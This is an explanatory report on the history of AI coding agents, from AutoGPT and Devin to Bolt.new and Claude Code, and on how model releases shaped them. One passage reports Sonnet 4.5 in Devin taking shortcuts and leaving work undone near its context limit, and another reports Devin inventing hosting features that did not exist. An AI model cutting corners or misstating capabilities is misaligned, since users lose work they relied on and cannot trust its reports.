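Anysphere waited 20 months after launching Cursor to add an agent, but other developers released agents straight away, before models could run them reliably. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs released in the spring of 2023, became famous within weeks but did little useful work. Devin, which the startup Cognition launched in March 2024, also failed at most tasks at first. Cognition kept adapting Devin to newer models, and the company's customers now include banks, carmakers and the US Navy.

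### The loop of spring 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Around the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, was trying to create a company that GPT-4 would run by itself. A friend called the prototype BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Nakajima then published a version with only 105 lines of code. According to BabyAGI's documentation, it repeated these steps in an endless loop:

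1. Take the first task from a list.
2. Send it to the model, along with the overall objective and the results of earlier tasks.
3. Store the answer in a database.
4. Ask the model for new tasks based on that answer, and put the list in a new order.

The original BabyAGI had no step that checked whether an answer was right. Wrong answers went into the database and influenced later tasks. The program also produced only text, so it could draft an email but not send it.

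AutoGPT could act by running commands from GPT-4. In each round, the model wrote down its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT ran the command and started the next round with the result. In an example from Xiao (2023), *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, the user wanted a website for to-do lists. AutoGPT began by searching for the latest version of a web framework, and GPT-4 wrote "None" as its criticism of this plan.

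By 21 April AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, according to *Agents on the Brain* by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. But users reported that it often got stuck, sometimes repeating itself all night. Xiao blamed its small set of commands and GPT-4's poor ability to divide a task into steps that those commands could carry out. Sequoia also said that the agents got little feedback from outside and did not "take a step back" when they needed to. A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both programs and found no practical task that either did well.

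Staff at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT measured the problem with GAIA, a test of questions that are simple for people but take several steps to answer, such as finding a figure on a government website. People got 92% right. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) called AutoGPT's results with GPT-4 "disappointing". *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent system, lists AutoGPT's scores as 15.05% on questions of up to about five steps, 0.63% on those of roughly five to ten, and zero on the longest. GPT-4 without AutoGPT scored 9.68%, 1.89% and zero. AutoGPT's loop therefore seems to have helped on short questions but not on longer ones, although the middle scores differ by only a handful of questions.

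By 2025, general-purpose agents did far better on GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 answered about 50% of the public questions and Claude Opus 4 answered 64.8%. Developers had also improved the scaffolds, so better models explain only part of the gain.

### How errors compound

If errors are independent and never repaired, an agent that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. This probability falls to one half at *N* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

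| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 693 |

Xiao observed that AutoGPT often took about 50 steps to do a small task. At GPT-4's prices, such a run cost $14.40 if each step filled the model's context window. If a user repeats the run until it succeeds, one success costs about $187 on average when each step is 95% reliable, and about $24 when each step is 99% reliable. That improvement of four percentage points per step makes the agent almost eight times as likely to finish a run, without any change to its code.

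Agents can also improve by repairing their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance of lasting damage at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five errors does as well as one that errs on 1% and repairs none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and a newer model, and found that the newer one adapted to mistakes much more often instead of repeating the failed action.

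Agents were still poor at repairing their errors in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often agents repair their errors and succeed.

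Real failure rates may also change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fit Kwa and colleagues' data well. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but Kwa and colleagues found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long.

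Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if each task's failure rate were constant, because agents would fail the hard tasks early and mostly easy ones would remain. Either way, the table is probably too pessimistic about the longest tasks.

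### Devin's launch

Cognition started in January 2024 and announced Devin on 12 March. Devin was a more complete product than AutoGPT. Each Devin had its own isolated computer with a command line, a code editor and a browser, and users could follow its work and correct it. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (2024) that it could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". An agent that makes 1,000 decisions per task and repairs no errors must get each decision right 99.93% of the time to finish half of its tasks.

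Cognition tested Devin on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Devin received each report and the project's code, and had up to 45 minutes to fix the problem. Automated tests then checked the fix. Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen problems, or 13.86%, according to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% when the model was told which files to edit.

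Those earlier models had to write a fix without testing it, while Devin could run code and correct itself. In one case it copied a faulty line from the problem report, saw the tests fail and fixed the line. Most of its successes took more than ten minutes, which suggests the loop was now helping, but Devin still failed on 86% of the problems.

Cognition also lost some trust over the launch. One of its videos presented Devin as completing a paid job from Upwork, a website for freelancers. In April 2024 the software developer Carl Brown showed that Devin had not done the job as advertised and had spent time fixing errors in its own code, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

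### A better model and two outside trials

Cognition had bet on agents that would work in the cloud for hours, but for its first year models could not support this, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Silas Alberti, who leads Cognition's research, dates the first real improvement to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 in late 2024, the first model that could reliably use one tool after another. With it, Cognition's own engineers merged 3.5 times as many of Devin's pull requests each week, according to Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer*, an interview with Wu and his co-founder Walden Yan.

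Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, nine months after announcing it, at $500 a month. An engineer at Liquid AI gave it ten tasks that month. Devin fully completed only the simplest, and the trial cost $212 (*Testing Devin*, 2024).

Answer.AI, a small research laboratory, spent a month testing Devin and published the results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded at three of 20 tasks and failed at 14, and the other three results were inconclusive. The laboratory's list of tasks breaks down as follows:

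| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyze existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin moved data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets with only a few minutes of human help. But it spent more than a day trying to put several applications into one deployment on a hosting service that did not allow this, and it made up features the service did not have. One team member spent several hours on a new feature with Devin, then gave up and wrote it alone in 90 minutes.

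The testers could not predict which tasks would succeed, so they had to check everything. Several tasks involved Answer.AI's own unusual programming tools, which made the trial harder than ordinary work. With 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 38%.

Devin ran on Sonnet 3.6 at its public release, so Answer.AI's testers probably used the same model that had helped Cognition so much. But Cognition's engineers, unlike new customers, already knew which tasks suited Devin. Answer.AI preferred tools such as Cursor, which let a programmer correct the model after each small step, before errors compound.

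### Rebuilding Devin for Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025. Cognition had been testing the model for several days and offered it in Devin immediately, but it also rebuilt the agent. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) explains that the model worked differently, in ways that "broke our assumptions" about how to design an agent.

One difference was that Sonnet 4.5 summarized its progress and hurried to finish as a session approached the limit of its *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work undone. It also consistently underestimated the space it had left, so it rushed even when there was plenty. Cognition had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition also found that the model stopped rushing when it turned on a window of one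 million tokens but used no more than 200,000.

Sonnet 4.5 also saved notes to files without being told to. Cognition tested whether these notes could replace its own software for condensing long sessions. The notes left out important details and performance fell, so Cognition kept its software. By contrast, the Claude Code team has removed parts of its scaffold as models improved.

Other new behaviors helped with some tasks and caused problems with others. The model ran several commands at once, which saved time but filled the context window sooner. It wrote short scripts to check its work, which made long tasks more reliable. But when two local servers tried to use the same port, the model built a complicated workaround instead of shutting one down.

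The rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% higher on Cognition's tests of junior developers' work. Its planning improved by 18%. Cognition did not publish a score for Sonnet 4.5 in the old scaffold, so the rebuild's own contribution is unknown. The company released the new version as a preview and kept the old Devin for customers who preferred it.

Users who chose the preview could use the model on the day it was released, even though it did not fit the old scaffold. Early access had given Cognition time to find the problems, and the changes it described were mostly to prompts and context management. Yan told Anthropic that Cognition usually makes a "straight swap" on the first day if it is confident that a model is better in every respect. But Wu said in the same interview that prompts, tool definitions and safeguards have to change whenever a different model takes over part of the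 work. Roughly 50 to 70 engineers work on this. The interview is marketing for Anthropic's models, so this admission of how much work they require is more credible.

In November 2025, Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* reported hundreds of thousands of merged pull requests. It rated Devin senior at understanding a project's code but still junior at carrying out work. According to Alberti, the full version of the founding bet became possible only with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, about 27 months after Devin's launch.

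### Whether launching early paid off

Devin's annual recurring revenue was $1 million in September 2024, six months after launch. Wu reported in *Funding, growth, and the next frontier of AI coding agents* (2025) that it had reached $73 million by June 2025. Most of the growth therefore came after Sonnet 3.6 and the public release. Cognition then bought Windsurf, a code editor, which more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue, so later company figures include Windsurf as well as Devin.

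In May 2026 Cognition reported annualized revenue of $492 million, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*. By 3 December it was over $1.4 billion, and investors valued the company at $78 billion (Cognition, 2026). The bank Citi had deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) presents the company's freedom to combine its own models with those of different suppliers as an advantage over companies tied to one provider. In August, however, The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported that the company was spending cash quickly.

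Waiting for better models was cheap for Cognition, whose total net spending from its founding to September 2025 was under $20 million. In return it got a working product, tests for new models and experience of how agents fail. It also sent Anthropic many examples of Devin's work, which Yan said had improved later models. A company that launches early can therefore help improve the models it is waiting for.

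Cognition may not have needed to sell Devin so early to gain this. It could have tested the agent privately and avoided some of the public criticism. The makers of Bolt, a tool for building apps, instead shelved their prototype until a better model arrived. Cognition also rebuilt Devin's isolated computers many times, partly to make them start faster, so even the parts that did not depend on a model were unfinished at launch. But large companies bought Devin despite the bad early reviews, so the loss of trust does not seem to have lasted.

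BabyAGI had much less that a better model could have made useful. Anyone could copy its short loop, and it had no paying customers or secure workspace. Nakajima had archived the original by September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, shortly before Sonnet 3.6 arrived.

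## Bolt.new: the same idea before and after one model release

Cognition sold Devin before a model could run it well. StackBlitz, a small company in San Francisco, instead shelved its prototype in early 2024 because the models of the time made too many mistakes. The prototype turned a written description into a web application. StackBlitz returned to the idea that summer with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and launched the product, Bolt.new, on 3 October 2024. Within four weeks, Bolt.new had several times the annual recurring revenue (ARR) that StackBlitz had built up in seven years.

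The company, its founders and the idea were the same both times, so Bolt is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances change only one factor. It falls short of one because more than the model changed between February and October.

### A computer inside a browser tab

Eric Simons and Albert Pai founded StackBlitz in 2017. According to Contrary Research, they had seen many students at their earlier online programming school give up before writing any code because they could not set up their computers. A programmer normally has to install a runtime, packages of other people's code and a local server before a web application will run. Most online editors avoided this by renting each user a virtual machine, a share of a computer in a data center.

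StackBlitz built WebContainers, a development environment that runs on the user's own computer inside a browser tab. It relies on WebAssembly, which lets modern browsers run low-level code quickly, and service workers, which can answer a page's network requests without contacting a server. Together, they let a browser run Node.js, the software behind many web servers, and open the pages it serves.

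In the Latent Space podcast *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, recorded six weeks after the launch, Simons said that converting an existing operating system for the browser produced a large, slow file, so the team wrote its own, which took up about one megabyte. It starts in roughly 100 milliseconds, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Software Supernova*. StackBlitz put a first version online in 2021, with help from Google's Chrome engineers.

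Apart from the AI model, an extra user costs StackBlitz almost nothing in computing. But professional programmers already had working computers and saw little reason to pay. By 2024 StackBlitz had more than three million monthly users but less than $1 million in annual recurring revenue. In December 2023 its board had told Simons to show real progress by the end of 2024 or close the company, according to *Why Bolt.new Won and Most DevTools AI Pivots Failed* (Melnikova, 2025). Melnikova works for Evil Martians, a software agency that has worked for StackBlitz since 2021.

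### From the prototype to the launch

StackBlitz tried to build the app generator in January and February 2024 with leading models that Simons did not name. The models could not write accurate code quickly enough without a lot of added retrieval, which caused other problems. Poyar's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* dates the prototype to February, StackBlitz's access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to June, and the project's restart to 1 July. Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz* dates the first encounter with the model to May or June.

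Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public on 20 June, so StackBlitz had a head start of a few weeks at most. Casetext, by contrast, had GPT-4 for almost six months before its public release and launched CoCounsel before that release. Bolt launched 105 days after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, and StackBlitz spent 94 of those days building it.

Much of that work went into the interface. StackBlitz's existing product was a code editor, which made no sense for people who would never read the code. The team started again, asking what they would design if they were inventing the product that day. Visitors to Bolt saw a text box and could use it without logging in.

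The team also had to write the agent. Dominic Elm, who had worked in machine learning before leading the engineering of WebContainers, led this work. The agent divided a request into smaller tasks and did them in a set order. Simons credited this approach to Artifacts, a feature of Anthropic's chatbot that shows documents and small programs beside the conversation.

Once the model had written the files, WebContainers installed the packages the application needed and displayed it running. Because StackBlitz had written the operating system itself, it could record errors at every level, from a failed package installation to a fault on the finished page. Bolt showed the user these errors with a "fix it" button, which sent the model the error messages and the state of the application so it could try again.

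Early testers also wanted to publish their work, so StackBlitz connected Bolt to Netlify, a hosting company that can put files online before the user has opened an account. StackBlitz did not have time to automate databases, logins and payments, and these became the most common requests after the launch. Users who needed them had to set up accounts with other services by hand.

So by the start of 2024, StackBlitz had a runtime and an idea, but no product that could switch to a new model overnight. It might have launched closer to 20 June if it had finished the interface in the spring, but that would have been risky for a company close to shutting down. StackBlitz tried about five products that year, and time spent polishing one that didn't work would have left less for the others.

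### Revenue after the launch

StackBlitz announced Bolt with a single tweet and a 43-second video. These are the main figures that Simons and others have given since:

| Time since launch | ARR | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | $0.7 million | Poyar |
| First day | $60,000 added | Contrary Research |
| 4 weeks | $4 million | Poyar |
| 8 weeks | $20 million | The Cognitive Revolution |
| 2 months | More than $8 million | Latent Space |
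| 5 months | $40 million | Poyar |

Accounts of the earlier revenue differ. Melnikova called it "practically zero", while the transcript of Simons's conference talk *Bolt.new* (2025) gives $7.7 million. The larger figure is almost certainly a mishearing of $0.7 million, because Simons said in the same talk that another $100,000 by the end of the year would have been "game-changing".

The two figures for the second month are easier to reconcile. Latent Space gave a lower bound, and its hosts, one of whom had invested in StackBlitz, said they knew more than they could share. In the sixth week, Simons said that Bolt had just been adding about half a million dollars of ARR a day. Poyar gives three months for the first $20 million, but Asplund's *Bolt.new at $40M ARR* also dates that milestone to November 2024.

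An ARR of $4 million is only about $330,000 a month, but some customers were clearly getting something valuable. Simons described a product manager in Thailand who had been quoted $5,000 and three months for an app about viral videos. She bought Bolt's $50 monthly plan and built the app within two weeks.

StackBlitz had fewer than 20 employees and was not ready for the demand. Its only paid plan cost $9 a month, and customers used up their allowance on the first day. Simons worked through a weekend to add plans of up to $200. Contrary Research reports that Bolt also temporarily used up Anthropic's computing capacity. The same kind of shortage could delay a popular new model in Cursor.

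### Replit Agent and Lovable

Bolt's October 2024 launch fell between those of two similar products. Replit, which had run an online programming environment since 2016, introduced Replit Agent in September. Lovable, a startup founded in 2023, launched its app builder in November, according to its *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). According to the show notes to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside Bolt*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened up the whole market for turning text into apps.

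The timing is consistent with a shared capability threshold, but it is weaker evidence than StackBlitz's own history. Launch dates don't show whether Replit or Lovable had tried the same thing with earlier models and failed. The companies could also see one another's work, and investors were already excited about AI coding tools such as Cursor.

Models were apparently good enough to generate user interfaces before they could build whole applications with little correction, which was what StackBlitz needed. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, announced v0 in October 2023, eight months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It generated user interfaces from descriptions, without the database and server behind them.

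Comparing Bolt with Lovable also helps to separate the model's contribution from that of WebContainers. Melnikova argues that StackBlitz's secret was its browser technology, which no other company had, and the new way of working it made possible. She says it could not have been the AI, because "everybody has access to Anthropic". But Lovable also reached $40 million in ARR after five months, without seven years of work on a runtime. *Now you can have an agent navigate it* (Constantin, 2026) gives Lovable's revenue as $600 million by September 2026.

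The better model is therefore a more convincing explanation than the WebContainers runtime for why these products could succeed in late 2024. The runtime probably helped StackBlitz be among the first and serve a sudden influx of users cheaply.

### What else changed

Simons told Evil Martians that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period." On Latent Space he was more measured, calling the model a tenfold multiplier and estimating that prompts and other engineering could add another factor of three or four. These were rough figures given in conversation, but if they are close to right, the agent that StackBlitz wrote that summer also mattered a good deal.

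StackBlitz didn't publish a test of the February prototype with the new model, or of the October product with an old one. Between the two attempts, it changed the interface, the agent, the error handling and how users published their work. Anthropic introduced Artifacts on the same day as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the better model arrived with an example of how to use it.

The evidence from a later upgrade has the same weakness. Anthropic updated the model in October 2024 (Cognition's Silas Alberti calls this version Sonnet 3.6), and Simons saw a "huge bump" in the share of visitors who became paying customers. But StackBlitz had released a new version of its agent at about the same time.

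A fairly inexpensive test could measure the model's effect on the product, though not on demand. StackBlitz made the core of Bolt open source, including its instructions to the model, and volunteers soon adapted it to work with other models. Someone could give the autumn 2024 version the same 100 requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with a leading model from February of that year, then count the working applications each model produced.

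Demand was hard to foresee even with the right model. Simons said that Bolt's early testers reacted exactly as testers of StackBlitz's editor had, and almost nobody paid for that editor. He had expected to make more money by licensing WebContainers to other companies, and StackBlitz released Bolt's core partly to attract them. StackBlitz could see that the code was much better, but it did not know that the improvement was enough to create a large business.

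Almost everything known about the shelved prototype comes from Simons, so the agreement between Poyar, Contrary Research and Evil Martians is weaker evidence than it looks. Simons also had reasons to praise Anthropic, which supplied his model and had published a case study about Bolt. His memory for dates is imperfect too. In the sixth week after the launch, he said his mother had made her first website with Bolt two weeks earlier. A few months later, he told The Cognitive Revolution that she had made it a couple of weeks before the launch, about six weeks earlier than his first account implied.

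The order of events is more reliable than the exact dates. Simons described the failed attempt in November 2024, within a year of making it, and he had little reason to invent a failure. The idea was probably impractical for StackBlitz with the models of early 2024 and practical with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is much less certain how much of the later revenue came from the model.

### Customers who left and customers who stayed

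In early 2025 Simons said that Bolt's churn, the share of customers who cancel, was around 25%, compared with as much as 70% for some other consumer AI products. He did not say whether this was monthly, which would leave only about 3% of customers after a year, or annual, which would leave 75%. Growth also slowed, from about $10 million of added ARR a month in the first two months to about $7 million a month in the next three.

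Consumer churn eventually led Bolt to change direction. In early 2026, Simons told Asplund in *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding* that people building side projects had not been a good basis for a business because they could switch to a competitor at no cost. Product and engineering teams stayed about as long as customers of ordinary business software do, so Bolt focused on them from the third quarter of 2025.

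Large companies wanted Bolt to use their own buttons, menus and other components, so that engineers could put its output into real products without starting over. StackBlitz first studied each customer's code by hand, then wrote software to document it and trained models on the results. The work took six to nine months. Business customers provided about a quarter of revenue by early 2026, and Simons expected that share to exceed half within the year.

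The runtime became more financially valuable as Bolt grew. In Bolt's first weeks, the company made almost no margin on what it charged for the model. Sacra, a firm that studies private companies, put the company's gross margin at roughly 40% in May 2025, and Simons put it at about 70% in early 2026. He said WebContainers saved the company millions of dollars a month that competitors spent on virtual machines.

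Businesses are slower to start than the consumers of 2024, who could have a website within minutes. The average customer now deploys a first app within 34 days, according to company figures reported by Lagonsin (2026) in *Bolt.new buys Dokai to bolster enterprise AI agents*. For Bolt, then, the people who could start using a new model fastest were also the most likely to leave. According to Bolt.new's *Bolt AI builder* page, the product now chooses a suitable model for each task, so customers who stay don't have to notice a new release to benefit from it.

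## Claude Code: a tool its maker designed for the next model

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files, edits code and runs software on the user's computer. It began as a program for the terminal, a window where programmers type commands. Boris Cherny, an engineer, built the first version in September 2024, when Anthropic's models could not yet write code he could rely on. Anthropic was waiting for its own models to improve, while StackBlitz and Cognition had to wait for another company's.

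### From a prototype to all of Cherny's code

Cherny joined Anthropic that September, on a small team called Labs that tried out product ideas. He built a terminal program on his own initiative. He told Platformer in *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he wanted to learn how the company's API worked, and that a terminal program was the easiest thing to build because it needed no graphical interface. He gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a tool for running commands and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a short script, in a language Cherny did not know, that looked up the song in his music player.

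His post about the demonstration got two reactions from colleagues. But some weeks later he released a version inside the company, and 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day. They mostly gave it small jobs, such as running Git (a program that tracks versions of code) and writing tests, where a mistake did little harm. Anthropic kept the tool in-house for four or five months, partly because it was not sure the agent was safe. It released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 with a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

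Cherny gave two podcast interviews around the first anniversary of the release. On the Lightcone Podcast, in a transcript published by Versolexis, he said that Claude Code had written about 10% of his code at launch. On Lenny's Podcast, also transcribed by Versolexis, he put it at 20% and gave later figures too:

| Date | Anthropic's new model | Share of Cherny's code written by Claude Code | Months since the prototype |
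|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | None (3.5 Sonnet in use) | Almost none | 0 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% or 20% | 5 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | About 30% | 8 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 14 |

These are one person's recollections, but a post from the time supports the last row. In December 2025, Cherny reported 259 pull requests in 30 days and said that Claude Code, using Opus 4.5, had written every line (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025).

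Claude Code was not a hit at first. Cherny said it took many months for people to understand what it was for, and that growth first rose markedly with Opus 4. Even then, he used Cursor, a rival product, for most of his own code. By February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Claude Code wrote 4% of all public commits on GitHub.

In May 2025 Cherny predicted at an Anthropic conference that programmers might not need a code editor by the end of the year. The audience gasped. He later said that he had only extended the line on a chart of how much code Claude was writing. His figures are consistent with a wide range of dates. If Claude's share of the code grew exponentially from 20% in February to 30% in May, it would reach 100% around February 2026. If it started from 10% in February, it would get there around September 2025. The real date fell between the two, so the method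 worked, but a founder with the same two data points could have been several months early or late.

### The reasoning behind the six-month rule

Cherny advises founders to "build for the model six months from now" by finding a task that current models do badly, building a product for it and waiting for models to improve. He accepts that customers may not want the product at first, but argues that a founder who waits until the model is ready will lose to one who already has a product. Kevin Weil of OpenAI gave similar advice, but with a shorter wait.

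Cherny also argues for leaving out scaffolding. He estimates that it can improve results by 10% to 20% in some domains, but that the next model then wipes out the gain. He therefore regards all scaffolding as technical debt, work that someone will have to undo later. A framed copy of *The Bitter Lesson* hangs where his team sits. In that essay, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task.

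Whether the scaffold is worth building depends on how soon a better model arrives. Suppose a team spends three months raising its product's success rate from 50% to 58%, and three months later a new model reaches 70% without the extra software. Customers had a better product for three months, and the team gave up three months of other work. Anthropic could easily do without the 8-point improvement, but a startup without it might lose the customers whose payments cover its salaries.

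Ramp, which sells finance software, follows nearly the same rule when it builds agents for its own staff. Its chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, said in Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet* that the company aims three to six months ahead because it had removed scaffolding "over and over again" as better models made it unnecessary. He added that Ramp also had to make the product work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

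Claude Code took longer than six months. Opus 4 arrived eight months after the prototype, and Cherny stopped writing code by hand after 14 months. He gives two accounts of the early days that do not quite fit together, though they can both be true of different abilities. In one, the model "couldn't code yet" and he was betting on a better one. In the other, there was a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do things for which nobody had built a product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already use a computer through typed commands, as the music question showed, but it could not yet be trusted with a large change to a program. The first ability made Claude Code useful from its first week, so it had users before models gained the second.

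### General tools and deleted features

Many AI products in 2024 gave a model one fixed step in a larger program. Cherny's team instead let the model decide which tools to use and in what order. The most important tool was the command line, because a model can use it to search files, run tests and start almost any other program. The team also kept the terminal interface because they could not think of a graphical one that would still be relevant in six months.

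The team adds and removes tools every couple of weeks. According to Cherny, by February 2026 no part of Claude Code was more than six months old, and most of the code was less than a couple of months old. His colleagues Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar described more recent cuts in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). The team had removed its special tools for searching files because the model could search with ordinary commands. For the newest models, it had also shortened the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends with every request, by 80%.

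Much of the deleted text had helped earlier models. Models of about the Opus 4 generation needed many examples, but newer ones produced better ideas without them. An instruction to always verify changes to a web page was wrong in perhaps one case in ten, such as when the user only wanted to replace a word. Weaker models needed that rule anyway, but it became unnecessary once models could judge when to test. OpenAI similarly found in its own trials, quoted by Willison, that shorter system prompts improved coding agents' scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut costs by a third or more.

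Old instructions can therefore do harm as well as waste space, and they can keep a product from benefiting fully from a better model until someone removes them. Older models still need the long prompt, so Claude Code now has a different prompt for each model. The team argues for thin scaffolds but still has some work to do at every release.

*Plan mode* is a small example of this. Users had been asking Claude to think a task through without writing code yet. Cherny noticed these requests at 10 p.m. one Sunday and wrote the feature in about 30 minutes, and users had it on Monday morning. It adds one sentence to the prompt, asking the model not to code. The user reads and corrects the plan, then tells the model to go ahead.

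With models from mid-2025, the user also had to supervise the work after approving the plan, because the model could stray from it. With Opus 4.5 and especially 4.6, Claude nearly always carried out a good plan correctly. Cherny started about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. While Claude wrote a plan in one session, he started another plan in a second session, and he told each session to go ahead once its plan was good. Claude Code had also begun to enter plan mode by itself. In February 2026, Cherny thought users might not need plan mode "in a month".

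If he was right, the team would lose half an hour's work. Casetext's engineers, by contrast, spent weeks getting GPT-4 to produce valid JSON, and Cognition added reminders to Devin's prompts because Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much space it had left in its context window. Each of these workarounds addressed a fault in a particular model. Plan mode would still be partly useful with a better model, because people would still have to decide what they want built.

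Cherny's rule makes it easy to overlook the drawbacks of a thin scaffold. In Claude Code's first months, users did the checking that other products left to software. Wu remembered reading every permission request from Claude 3.7 Sonnet "extremely carefully" and frequently refusing. Programmers can do this because they understand the commands, have tests and can undo a change. A lawyer in 2023 could not have checked an invented court case so easily, and Casetext could not have sold its product without its retrieval system and fixed steps. A thicker scaffold can also still get better results from a model. Opus 4.7 did better on Tunguz's coding benchmark in Cursor than in Claude Code.

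Anthropic removes help that the model no longer needs, and it also adds features that newer models can use. *Auto mode*, released in March 2026, uses a second model to decide whether the agent may run each command without asking. *Dynamic workflows* let Claude divide a large job among many copies of itself, and Cherny told Fortune (2026) that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude now writes the prompts. Neither feature would have been much use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Cherny says went off course after 30 seconds.

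Users sometimes object when the team removes a feature. When the models became better at choosing which files to read, the team replaced the on-screen list of files with a short summary. It tested the change on its own staff for a month, but users on GitHub complained that they wanted the details, so the team added a setting to restore them. Cherny also misjudged how long the terminal would last, since a year earlier he would have given it three months.

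### How coding agents spread on GitHub

Cherny's account covers one programmer and one tool. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 public GitHub projects for signs of 63 coding agents between January 2025 and 21 February 2026. Every project had at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had been active shortly before the researchers drew the sample in August 2025.

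Agents often leave visible traces. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md and by default signs the commits it helps to write. The researchers searched for such files, for agents named as authors, and for labels and branch names typical of agents (a branch is a separate line of work within a project). They also checked the files that make Git ignore an agent's settings, since these reveal an agent even when its settings are not public. To test the method, they examined about 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged pull requests by hand, and found clear errors in eight of the commits and one of the pull requests.

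The researchers found traces of agents in 28,418 projects, or 22.2%. Some users hide their agents, so the researchers also made a higher estimate. Among projects with an agent's files, only 61% had commits that showed an agent at work. If commits reveal the same share of agent use in projects without those files, the 12,951 projects detected by commits alone imply about 21,220 projects that used agents. Adding the 15,467 projects with files brings the estimate to 28.7%, which the researchers call a very rough approximation.

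For 26,883 projects they could also date the first trace. The cumulative curve of these dates bends four times:

| When the curve bends | Direction | Products launched around then | Models released around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2025 | Up | Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Mid-May 2025 | Up | Codex, Jules and others | Claude Opus 4, later that month |
| September 2025 | Down | None named | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
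| Start of 2026 | Up | None named | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, in November |

Robbes and colleagues link the first two rises to products and the last to better models. It is impossible to tell whether the product or the model caused the first rise, because Anthropic released Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same day, and the cause of the second is hardly clearer. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, but adoption still grew more slowly until December, which is evidence against the idea that every good model brings in new users.

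The rise in early 2026 is the best evidence for building products ahead of model capability. Claude Code had been available for nine months when Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison recalls that he had not used Claude Code every day before then because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5 the first result was generally right, and OpenAI's November models brought the same improvement to its agent, Codex. He and many others experimented over the December holidays and were ready to use the agents for real work in January. For these enthusiasts, the lag between the new models' release and real use was about five or six weeks, which matches the timing of the rise.

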